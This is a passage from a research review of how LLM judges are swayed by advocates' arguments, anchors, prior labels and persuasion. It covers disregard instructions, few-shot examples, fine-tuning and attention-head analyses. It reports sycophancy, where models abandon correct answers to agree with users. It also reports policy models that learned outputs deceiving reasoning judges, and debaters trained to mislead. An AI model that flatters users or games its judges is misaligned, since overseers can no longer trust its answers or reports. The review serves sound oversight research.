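On the messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1 gave 17 fewer correct answers when shown the wrong label under the original prompt. With the warning, the total did not change, with a 95% interval from a loss of 5.0 percentage points to a gain of 4.6. GPT-4.1 still switched from the right label to the suggested wrong one in seven cases with the warning, compared with 17 under the original prompt.

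On the messages the classifier had got wrong, the warning only partly worked. The number of correct answers still fell by about a quarter when the wrong label appeared (from 66 to 50), compared with about half under the original prompt. Step-by-step analysis raised the number of correct answers on these messages, both with and without the label, but lowered accuracy on the others.

The warning therefore protected GPT-4.1 in one task and not in the other. The tasks differ in the kind of verdict, the number of items and what the prompt revealed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. GPT-4.1 also never received a correct earlier label, so the experiment could not show how much useful help the warning would have made it discard.

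### Older and more distant tests

An earlier experiment suggested that instructions to ignore something often fail. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, used questions from a prediction game, twelve of which included a guess from a supposed expert. They compared a model's answers after a low guess with its answers after a high one, then repeated the test with a prompt that asked the model to ignore the expert.

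For the temperature in Ottawa, the experts' guesses were 16 degrees Fahrenheit apart. GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 degrees apart without the instruction and 15.6 degrees apart with it. Across all twelve questions, the gap between GPT-4o's answers was on average 78% as large as the gap between the experts' guesses when the instruction was absent, and 88% as large when it was present. For GPT-4, the figures were 88% and 89%.

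Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both guesses at once. On the eight questions where the guesses fell on either side of the model's original answer, its new answer was very close to the original. But GPT-4 may just have averaged the two guesses. On the Ottawa question, the guesses were 60 and 76 degrees, and the midpoint, 68, was also GPT-4's original answer.

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four newer models an impossible task that involved no judging, in which a program rejected every submission. The models had to rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool that supposedly reset their "processing state" but changed nothing. All four gave lower ratings after using it, by 1.17 points on average.

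Szeider then told the models that the tool's language was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after using the tool, and the drops did not differ significantly from those without the instruction. The other two models provide little evidence either way, because Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison. A strain rating has no correct value to check against, so this is weaker evidence about judges than the compliance data. It does show that the tool's language still influenced two models from 2025 after a clear explanation of why it was irrelevant.

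Jurors have similar trouble when a court judge tells them to disregard evidence that the law does not allow. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. It found that such evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and that the instruction did not effectively eliminate this effect. In the two more recent studies in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2024), the standard instruction did not significantly change the odds of a not-guilty verdict. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence itself may have had little effect in those studies, leaving little for the instruction to undo.

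Despite the resemblance, jurors and language models may fail for different reasons. A juror can disregard an instruction out of resentment or because it seems to obstruct justice, but neither explanation easily fits a model asked to name the capital of Canada.

### Telling the judge what is wrong with the source

The disregard instructions described so far consisted of an order and, at most, a general statement that the text was irrelevant. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested telling the judge specifically what was wrong with the text's source.

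The judges checked citations of RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. A newer RFC often replaces an older one, and an answer that then cites the older one is wrong. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and could usually infer from these that one had replaced the other. In some conditions, they also saw a line from a record that listed whether the cited document was still in force.

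With an accurate record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 such errors. They also raised fewer false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. A judge that ignored the record would therefore have done worse.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. For 24 of the errors, the record now listed the outdated document as "in force", although the texts still showed that it was not. Different versions presented this faulty record as an official lookup, as an unverified note from an automated tagger, or as an official lookup with a warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. Each cell in the table gives the number of these 24 errors that the judge caught, followed by the number of false alarms on 48 correct answers that cited an updated document.

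| Judge | Texts only | Faulty record, official | Faulty record, unverified note | Faulty record, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23, then 8 | 9, then 0 | 24, then 10 | 23, then 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23, then 6 | 1, then 0 | 18, then 4 | 22, then 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17, then 9 | 9, then 4 | 17, then 9 | 17, then 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13, then 6 | 0, then 0 | 2, then 1 | 5, then 1 |

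The official record made every judge miss errors that the judge had caught from the texts alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's catches fell from 23 to 1. The result was the same when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements. Catches stayed low even when the line in the record read "no replacement recorded", which was true, so false statements in the record can't fully explain the misses.

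Lowering the record's standing or adding the warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges. The gains were statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had lost only eight catches, too few for its gain to be significant after correction. Gemma 4 26B recovered at most five of the 13 it had lost.

The false alarms also came back. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges went back to relying on the texts and did not weigh the record against them, but their totals suggest that the judges still used part of the record. It still correctly listed the replacement for the other 24 errors. The judges had caught 18 to 23 of those from the texts alone, and with the warning all four caught all 24. They evidently still relied on the record when it listed a replacement, and three of them relied on it much less when it listed none.

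That is a sensible response to a warning that the record may omit replacements, and it also explains the false alarms. The record correctly listed the updated documents as in force, but a judge warned about omissions cannot tell a correct "in force" from an incorrect one. It has to rely on the texts, and it sometimes makes mistakes when reading them. Some of those mistakes are debatable, because a few of the updates introduced a new version of a protocol that a reader might reasonably prefer to cite.

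In most of the misses under the official record, the judge passed the answer without comment. Shah and colleagues later let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had often detected a problem that the original reply format gave it no way to report. The other judges seldom or never used the option. Developers who want to know whether a judge has detected a contradiction should therefore give it a way to report one, though with some models this will reveal little.

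Instructions to jurors can have a similar side effect. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports that an instruction about the limits of human memory made jurors rely less on weak identifications, but that it did so while making them more sceptical of eyewitnesses and no better at telling strong testimony from weak.

Shah and colleagues suggest that their warning may have worked better than the one about prior scores because it described a specific, real defect and the judges could see the contradicting evidence. A judge given an advocate's argument often has neither a description of a specific defect nor contradicting evidence. The 2024 disregard instruction did not mention that the advocate had to defend every option in turn. Disclosing this would give the judge a reason to discount the advocate's endorsement while still checking its argument.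 But if the question were about a story the judge had not read, the judge would still have no text to check the argument against.

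## Showing the judge examples of correction, in the prompt or in training

A developer can show the judge how to treat an advocate instead of telling it. Anagnostidis and Bulian placed five solved cases before the real question. Each contained a question, an advocate's explanation and a judge's reply that was correct whatever the advocate had argued. When the advocate explained its answer, these examples weakened the advocate's influence on Falcon, barely changed it on Mixtral and strengthened it on Llama2.

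### An ambiguous lesson

Two invented examples show how a judge could draw the wrong lesson. In the first, the judge must name the capital of Australia. The advocate argues for Sydney because it is the largest city, and the judge answers Canberra. In the second, the judge must name the capital of Brazil. The advocate argues for Brasília because the government moved there in 1960, and the judge answers Brasília.

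The Australian example fits the rule "answer correctly", but it also fits "reject whatever the advocate proposes". The Brazilian example fits both "answer correctly" and "agree with the advocate". Together they rule out constant agreement and constant rejection, but they still fit "ignore advocates altogether".

What the judge learns from the examples therefore depends on how often the advocates in them are right, and Anagnostidis and Bulian's description of their five examples does not specify this. If they had picked each advocate's answer at random from four options, there would have been about a 24% chance that all five advocates were wrong and about a 10% chance that at least three were right.

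A judge that learned to answer every question correctly would agree with the advocate only when the advocate was right, so its influence score would be at the floor of about 0.32. The table gives the actual scores, with and without the disregard opening.

| Judge and what it read | Plain prompt | Five examples | Opening | Opening and five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, explanation | 0.865 | 0.959 | 0.775 | 0.951 |
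| Mixtral, explanation | 0.885 | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Falcon, explanation | 0.845 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.782 |
| Llama2, opinion only | 0.938 | 0.962 | 0.767 | 0.956 |
| Mixtral, opinion only | 0.922 | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Falcon, opinion only | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.765 | 0.613 |

With explanations, the examples reduced the influence above the floor by 23% for Falcon and 5% for Mixtral, but increased it by 17% for Llama2. They also undid almost everything the opening had achieved for Llama2. Llama2's rise to 0.959 does not depend entirely on the doubtful baseline of 0.865, because 0.959 is also higher than the 0.927 that the same judge and advocate scored in the comparison of model sizes.

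The examples also made the system prompt almost irrelevant when the advocate explained its answer. Without the opening, Llama2 scored 0.959 under all four system prompts, including the one with an instruction to ignore the advocate completely. Mixtral's scores stayed between 0.846 and 0.856, and Falcon's between 0.723 and 0.731.

For Falcon, the examples worked better without the opening when the advocate gave an explanation, but they helped against bare opinions only when combined with the opening. Using both against bare opinions produced 0.613, the lowest score in the grid, but 62% of the influence above the floor remained.

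### Did the judges copy the examples?

Llama2 may have copied a surface pattern from the examples. Each example showed an advocate's answer followed by a judge's answer, and if the two often matched, Llama2 could have learned to repeat the advocate's letter. Copying could also lower the score, because a judge that repeats a letter common in the examples will agree with the advocate only by chance. Falcon's drop might therefore also reflect copying rather than better judgment. The scores combine right and wrong proposals, so they can't be used to distinguish copying from a change in judgment.

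Earlier research is mixed on whether models learn from the labels in solved examples. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that giving examples random labels often made little difference to classification accuracy, which suggests that models mainly learn the format and the type of task. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models can follow reversed labels, so they can also learn the rule.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested separately how the decisions and the facts in past cases affect a model's answer. They gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, then changed either the decisions recorded for those cases or the facts. They chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one, a customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played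 for three hours. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six tries when the past cases were three near-copies of the request marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

Across 65 requests, switching the decisions recorded in the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When those cases carried no decisions, DeepSeek approved 59.2% of requests shown beside cases that deserved denial, but 33.1% of those shown beside cases that deserved approval. A request may look weaker next to stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's approval rate moved in the same direction as DeepSeek's in both comparisons.

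Recorded decisions had a much smaller effect when the past cases were not near-copies. In a further run with DeepSeek, their effect was 42.7 points when the past cases were variants of the same request and 9.0 points when they were variants of another request under the same policy. The effect of the facts shrank less, from 29.0 to 22.3 points.

This makes it unlikely that Llama2's rise came from copying the answers in the examples, because those answers belonged to other questions. Llama2 could still have copied how the judge's answer related to the advocate's. Yao and colleagues could not test this because their cases had no advocate. Their result on facts also raises the possibility that obviously bad arguments in the examples make a plausible argument for a wrong answer look better by comparison.

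The sycophancy study *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the "agree" rule. It used examples in which the model resists a mistaken user and, separately, examples in which it agrees with a user who is right. It tested three small models on NLPClaim, a set of claims about language tasks, and on Feedback, in which users state preferences that may conflict with the facts. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model sided with the user instead of answering honestly.

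| Model and question set | No examples | Three, user wrong | Eight, user wrong | Three, user right | Eight, user right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, NLPClaim | 74.4 | 43.9 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, NLPClaim | 45.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NLPClaim | 53.1 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Feedback | 56.9 | 38.8 | 56.9 | 27.6 | 38.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Feedback | 81.9 | 44.0 | 31.9 | 30.2 | 20.7 |
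| Llama-3.1-8B, Feedback | 86.8 | 72.8 | 80.7 | 86.8 | 62.3 |

Examples in which the user was right never increased agreement on these two sets, as they should have if the models had learned to agree. Examples of resistance increased agreement for Qwen and Llama on NLPClaim but reduced it for both on Feedback. The NLPClaim percentages seem to be based on about 80 questions, so changes of less than about 15 points could be chance. Both increases are smaller than that, but Gemma's drop from 74.4% to 43.9% with three examples is larger. That drop disappeared with eight examples.

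The "agree" rule is therefore a possible but weak explanation for Llama2. A direct test would vary how many of the five examples have an advocate who is right, while keeping the answer letters balanced.

### Training a judge to ignore explanations

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, changing its parameters or adding new ones, so its effect lasts, unlike that of examples in a prompt. Anagnostidis and Bulian fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 to ignore explanations, using conversations built from CommonsenseQA's training questions. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model learned to ignore explanations for wrong answers, but they plotted the influence of only those explanations, so we can't tell from their plot how much influence useful explanations lost.

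Training can also teach the wrong rule. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses exercises on greatest common divisors in which the user supplies the correct answer and the model confirms it. Models trained on these exercises learn to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones, which is the "agree" reading of the Brazilian example. Azarbal and colleagues had found the same effect in 2025.

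Another approach trains the model on its own unaided answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each plain question with a version in which the user prefers a wrong option, and trains the model to answer the second version as it answered the first. Because the targets come from the current model, the training avoids teaching it the habits of an older one. But the user is wrong in every pair, so the pairs never reward the model for accepting a good suggestion.

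*Wavering Oracles* (2026) uses a score called correction selectivity, which exposes a judge that ignores good suggestions:

*S* = *U* − *F*

*U* is the share of the judge's wrong answers that it corrects after right advice, and *F* is the share of its right answers that it abandons after wrong advice. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that ignores all advice or follows all of it scores 0.

Suppose again that a judge answers 70% of questions correctly by itself and that its advocate is right 90% of the time, whether or not the judge's own answer is correct. If the judge accepts 80% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones, it gains 216 right answers per 1,000 questions and loses 14, which raises its accuracy from 70% to 90.2%.

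### Prompts and fine-tuning compared

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) compared a protective prompt with fine-tuning on the same six models. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about general facts, medicine or hateful speech, then faced up to four rounds of persuasion toward the wrong answer. The protective prompt told the model to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments." For the fine-tuning, the researchers collected 500 cases per model in which persuasion had succeeded, trained the model on 400 of them to recognise the rhetoric and keep its answer, and tested it on the other 100.

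The table gives robustness, the percentage of cases in which the model did not move from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | No protection | Protective prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |

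The prompt worked far better than any of the 2024 warnings. One likely reason is that these models had answered before the persuasion began and so had an answer to maintain, while the 2024 judges saw the advocate's case before answering.

Fine-tuning did little for the two Llama models, even though they were trained on cases they had previously failed. The cause is unclear. GPT-4o-mini, which ended up the most robust, was trained differently, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but Mistral 7B, which improved the most, was trained with the same memory-saving form of LoRA as the Llama models.

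Asking the models to state their confidence changed some of the comparisons between the prompt and fine-tuning. With confidence stated, Mistral's robustness was 71.1% with the prompt and 51.2% after fine-tuning, while Llama 3.2-3B's was 14.4% with the prompt and 30.5% after fine-tuning. With neither protection, stating confidence lowered the robustness of every model except Llama 3.2-3B.

These figures measure only resistance to wrong persuasion. A model that never changed its answer would score 100%, so GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% could come from evaluating arguments well or from rarely changing its answer, whatever the argument. Questions that a model answers wrong at the start also count as robust, because the score falls only when a model abandons a right answer. When the fine-tuned Mistral had to state its confidence, it answered only 79.1% of questions correctly at the start, so about 21 points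 of its 51.2% score may come from questions it already had wrong.

### Training to resist and to accept

This kind of training risks making a model stubborn. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets. After each answer, they gave the model either an unsupported suggestion of a wrong answer or a reference note with real evidence. They then trained each model to prefer replies that kept right answers under pressure.

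This training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model worse at using evidence. The most extreme case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking set. Its yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading the evidence fell by 53.7 points.

Training on both skills together removed the trade-off in that case. Yielding fell by 26.4 points and the use of evidence improved slightly. In seven of the 16 combinations, though, joint training failed to improve both skills. Qwen3-8B was the hardest model to improve, perhaps because it rarely yielded to begin with.

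Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had more success with balanced training. They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with one trying to persuade the other, and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it and the turns that followed contained more right answers. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should resist persuasion and cases where it should accept it.

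The table compares this with training on resistance alone. The last column applies the selectivity formula to the two percentages, counting every failure to keep a right answer as a change to a wrong one.

| Model and training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 25.3% | 65.6% | −0.09 |
| Mistral-7B, resistance only | 64.7% | 22.4% | −0.13 |
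| Mistral-7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 27.1% | 59.2% | −0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, none | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 0.49 |

Resistance training made all three models less selective than they had been without training, and balanced training made all three more selective. A test of resistance alone would have made resistance training look like the better method. On a separate set of misinformation attempts, Llama-3.1-70B adopted 60.8% of the false claims without training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resistance training.

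The balanced models seem to decide by comparing how plausible the two answers are. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether Llama-3.1-8B would switch, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident each side sounded added no significant information. Comparing plausibility works on trivia, where a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. It should help much less when a judge knows too little to find the right answer more plausible, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle.

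Training on the reasoning itself might help with harder questions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on final answers alone leads models to reject valid feedback. Its method explores many lines of reasoning and rewards each step for how much it reduces uncertainty about the right answer. The paper reports gains in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4%. But this training requires known answers, so a judge for questions that nobody can check would have to carry the skill over from checkable ones.

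### Judges trained on misleading arguments

Training can make judges more consistent even when there is no advocate. Feng and colleagues took six judges fine-tuned on people's preferences between answers and compared each with the model it was fine-tuned from. Most of the fine-tuned judges were more consistent on hard comparisons.

A judge that supplies training rewards has a harder task, because the model being trained adapts to it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that reason before ruling learned to write outputs that also deceived other judges, including on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark. The paper recommends training judges on such outputs, among other measures. A fixed set of correction examples, in a prompt or in training data, cannot include tricks that a model discovers later.

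*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) trains its judge on arguments from a model that has learned to mislead. The judge reads a debate between opposing sides and decides whether a video is a scam. To train the debater, the researchers generate several debates about each video and keep one of those that push an untrained model hardest toward the wrong verdict. They split the training videos in half, train a debater on each half, and have each debater argue about the other half, so that the judge learns from arguments about videos the debater has not seen. For a quarter of the videos, they also train the judge without a debate, which preserves its ability to reach a verdict on its own.

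## Why the influence survives the prompt

A judge told to ignore an advocate still processes all of the advocate's text, and that alone may shift its answer. The judge may also know too little to recognize the argument's flaws, give too much weight to whoever is speaking, or use its reasoning to defend the suggested answer. Which prompts should work depends on which of these explanations apply.

### Text that leaves a trace

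A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called its internal state, for every token. Small components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model computes its next token from the final layer's state at the last position. An advocate's case for Toronto can therefore affect the answer only if information from it reaches that position. An instruction to ignore the case is more text for the same components to process, and it may not stop the transfer. If this explains the results, some influence should remain despite such instructions, and even text unrelated to the question should affect the answer.

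In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested anchoring with prompts that mention a number without recommending it, which the 2024 arithmetic experiment had not done. For example, they told the model that a slot machine had stopped on 114 before asking for a pelican's weight in kilograms. For other questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, such as 2,500 for the fjords in Norway, and then asked for the answer.

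Across 11 models, the share of questions that met the criteria for anchoring ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Unrelated numbers had less effect on the more capable models, and GPT-4o's answers changed on only 13% of the questions that included them. The measure for unrelated numbers counts any large, statistically significant change in either direction, so it is evidence that irrelevant text affects answers, but not that answers move toward the number.

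Huang, Bie and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B to find where anchoring happens. This method runs the model normally and stores its internal states, then runs it repeatedly on a corrupted input, restoring one stored state each time. If restoring a state brings back the original answer, the answer depended on information in that state. On ten questions, the states at the anchor's words mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers, and the researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow.

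That conclusion may go too far, because attention heads may already have copied the anchor's information to later positions by the middle layers. Restoring the states at the anchor's words would then make no difference, even if the anchor were still affecting the answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracked how strongly each layer favoured the right answer over a user's wrong opinion, and found that the opinion became dominant only around layer 19. The two results are compatible if the model processes the suggestion in early layers and the suggestion affects its choice in later ones.

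### How irrelevant text reaches the answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, followed this process in more detail. In their running example, a model completes "The capital of Germany is". They measured the change in the logit of "Berlin", the raw score the model converts into a probability. A preceding sentence that named Berlin as the capital raised the logit by 4.8, and one that named Munich lowered it by 2.6. An unrelated sentence about computers and mathematical simulations lowered it by 2.3, nearly as much as the false claim. If a competing word's score stays the same, a drop of 2.3 cuts Berlin's odds against it to about a tenth.

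The researchers traced the damage in five models. The models still retrieved information about Germany when the unrelated sentence was present. Some attention heads copied content about computers to the last position. Others, which the researchers call intrusion heads, shifted part of their attention from the question to the unrelated sentence and so supported Berlin less. Most of the loss came from this weaker support, and the words about computers did little to oppose Berlin directly.

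The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy on four sets of questions with added distractions. Replacing the internal state at the last position with the one from a run without the distraction recovered 97.6% of it on average. This requires a clean copy of the prompt, so it is useful as a diagnostic test but not as a practical defence. Blocking about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered 56.9%. Blocking twenty heads, including some that the model also uses to read helpful text, recovered only 30.5%.

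A broader intervention in the middle layers restored 41% to 90% of the correct answer's lost score, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a helpful sentence, a drawback it shares with disregard instructions. Blocking the ten selected heads largely avoided this problem. However, someone first has to mark which text the heads should not attend to, and a developer who knows that the text is irrelevant could delete it instead.

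These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and Kukreja and colleagues did not test an instruction to ignore the added text. Unlike an advocate, the added text did not argue for a wrong answer. The experiments show that text can interfere without persuading, but not how much of an advocate's influence comes from such interference.

### Can an instruction remove the trace?

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid certain concepts, for example by asking it to describe an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. They also trained simple classifiers to detect the forbidden concept in the model's internal states. The model never wrote the forbidden words when told not to, but used them in 10.0% of replies when the prompt did not raise the concept and in 48.3% when the prompt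 asked for it.

Inside the model, however, the classifiers detected the forbidden concept much more strongly than when the prompt didn't mention it, though less strongly than when it was requested. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed the same pattern when the instruction described the concept without naming it. The replies also remained slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. This evidence is correlational, and the trace may even help the model follow the instruction, because a model may need to represent a concept to avoid it.

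A ban can also backfire. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models told not to produce a concept can rebound toward it. The researchers disabled attention heads one at a time and typically traced at least 80% of the rebound to 15 to 20 heads out of more than 1,000. Other heads suppressed the concept. If the balance between these heads differs from model to model, the same ban could help one and harm another.

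This is a weak explanation for why the influence survived the 2024 disregard instruction. The instruction to ignore "any additional explanation and opinions" did not mention the advocate's answer, Toronto, in the way that a ban on thinking about white bears mentions white bears. The tasks also differ, since a judge can ignore the case for Toronto and still answer Toronto if that is its own view.

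A trace also cannot explain the direction of every effect. Explanations taken from other questions made all 14 JUPE judges more likely to reject an answer, although these explanations passed through the same components as the persuasive ones. The judges must have responded to whether the text supported the answer.

### Too little knowledge to judge the argument

Instructions to be critical rely on the judge being able to find a flaw when it looks for one. Anagnostidis and Bulian conclude that their judges reasoned too poorly to tell good arguments from bad ones. If they are right, a warning can make a judge that doesn't know the subject stricter but no better at spotting bad arguments, while a judge that knows the subject should need little warning. The advocate's influence should also fall as the judge's unaided accuracy rises, as it did across their question sets.

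A later experiment supports this prediction. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked six models about 3,000 questions with known answers, then asked again with a suggestion from the user or from a Stanford professor. The suggestion was always wrong and different from the model's original answer. Every model followed the suggestion more often on questions it had originally answered wrongly. Without written reasoning, for example, o3-mini followed the user's suggestion on about 13% of those questions and about 5% of the questions it had answered correctly. Since every suggestion was wrong, the difference cannot come from the truth being easier to argue for.

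But knowledge does not fully protect a judge. JUPE's judges accepted more wrong answers even on easy questions that they could almost always answer correctly themselves. The judges were also still using the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type.

In a test with nine judges, explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 16 percentage points with clean images and by 18 to 19 points when the researchers compressed the images or added visual noise. The small increase fits the idea that judges rely on explanations because they cannot see the evidence well, but most of the effect was present even with clean images.

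Adding relevant knowledge to the prompt did not reliably reduce anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues gave two models useful background that did not include the answer. On the 60 questions that first asked for a comparison with a number, the share of anchored questions rose from 38.3% to 43.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 43.3% to 38.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each change amounts to about three questions and could easily be due to chance.

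Lack of knowledge therefore explains why some judges are easier to mislead than others, and why a warning to be critical often fails to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. It does not explain why a judge that can answer correctly on its own accepts a different answer when an advocate argues for it.

### Deference to whoever is speaking

A judge might follow the advocate's answer because it treats the advocate as someone to agree with. If so, the same argument should have less effect when presented as material to evaluate than as a user's objection. A prompt that changes the judge's role should also work better than one that only asks for more scrutiny.

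*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested this with eight models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and explained its reasoning. The researchers then found another model that disagreed and used its reasoning as a counterargument. In one condition, the counterargument came from the user in the next turn of the conversation. In the other, the model saw its original answer and the counterargument side by side in a new prompt and picked the more accurate one. The original answer was right in about half of the cases, and in the rest the counterargument supported the right answer.

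On average, the models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time when the user raised it in a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. Each cell in the table gives the rebuttal result first, then the side-by-side result. As before, selectivity is the second column minus the first.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
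| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5%, then 22.3% | 45.6%, then 41.1% | 0.18, then 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5%, then 13.4% | 49.0%, then 39.7% | 0.26, then 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8%, then 16.3% | 48.1%, then 39.7% | 0.27, then 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5%, then 56.1% | 80.3%, then 73.6% | 0.14, then 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8%, then 35.7% | 46.6%, then 54.5% | 0.20, then 0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3%, then 43.4% | 91.6%, then 69.7% | 0.11, then 0.26 |
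| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6%, then 25.7% | 80.6%, then 55.6% | 0.31, then 0.30 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7%, then 35.5% | 89.1%, then 71.3% | 0.22, then 0.36 |

Seven of the eight models were less willing to change their answer when they compared the two answers side by side than when they received a rebuttal, but most also corrected fewer of their mistakes. Only Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout became much more selective about which answers they changed, and they account for nearly all the average gain. If half the original answers were right and the models never chose a third option, average accuracy would be about 60.6% after a rebuttal and 62.3% after a side-by-side comparison.

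A signal detection analysis of the average rates gives a similar result. Discriminability rose only from 0.54 to 0.64, while the criterion moved from −0.15 to +0.18, so the conversation mainly affected how readily the models accepted a new answer. Removing the user did not make them reliable judges, since they still abandoned 31% of their right answers when comparing answers side by side.

Some of the difference may also come from order or from the instruction, since the experiment changed both along with the speaker. In one condition, the rebuttal came last in the conversation, while the other put both answers in one prompt and explicitly asked for a comparison.

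Short replies provide better evidence that how an answer is presented matters. When a user simply wrote that the answer "should be" another letter, models adopted that letter 84.5% of the time and abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers. When the user presented the same letter as reasoning to assess, but attached no reasoning, models adopted it 24.1% of the time. Neither message gave a reason, although the second also told the model to consider its earlier analysis.

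The models did respond to argument quality, however. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score 319 pairs of original and opposing arguments out of 25. On average, the opposing argument scored 0.89 points higher than the original when it had persuaded the model, and 2.58 points lower when it had not. The scores varied widely within both groups, so quality was only one of several influences.

Models also defer to sources other than the user. In most comparisons by Feng, Chen and colleagues, models followed the professor more often than the user, which agrees with Shapira and colleagues' finding that credible sources have more influence. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception when it reasoned in writing, abandoning 25.1% of its right answers for the user and 18.4% for the professor.

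Presentation also affects the judge's ratings when there is no user to agree with. In the original format, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into one open-ended response, the increase was 0.20 to 0.23. Ratings without explanations were similar in both formats.

Deference to the most recent speaker fits the 2024 judges' behavior better than deference to every speaker. A judge that deferred to every speaker would also obey a developer who told it to ignore the advocate, but these judges hardly responded to that instruction, which came before the advocate's case. Deference to the most recent speaker would also explain why the instruction worked less well than opening the judge's own reply with a statement disregarding the advocate, since that statement came after the case.

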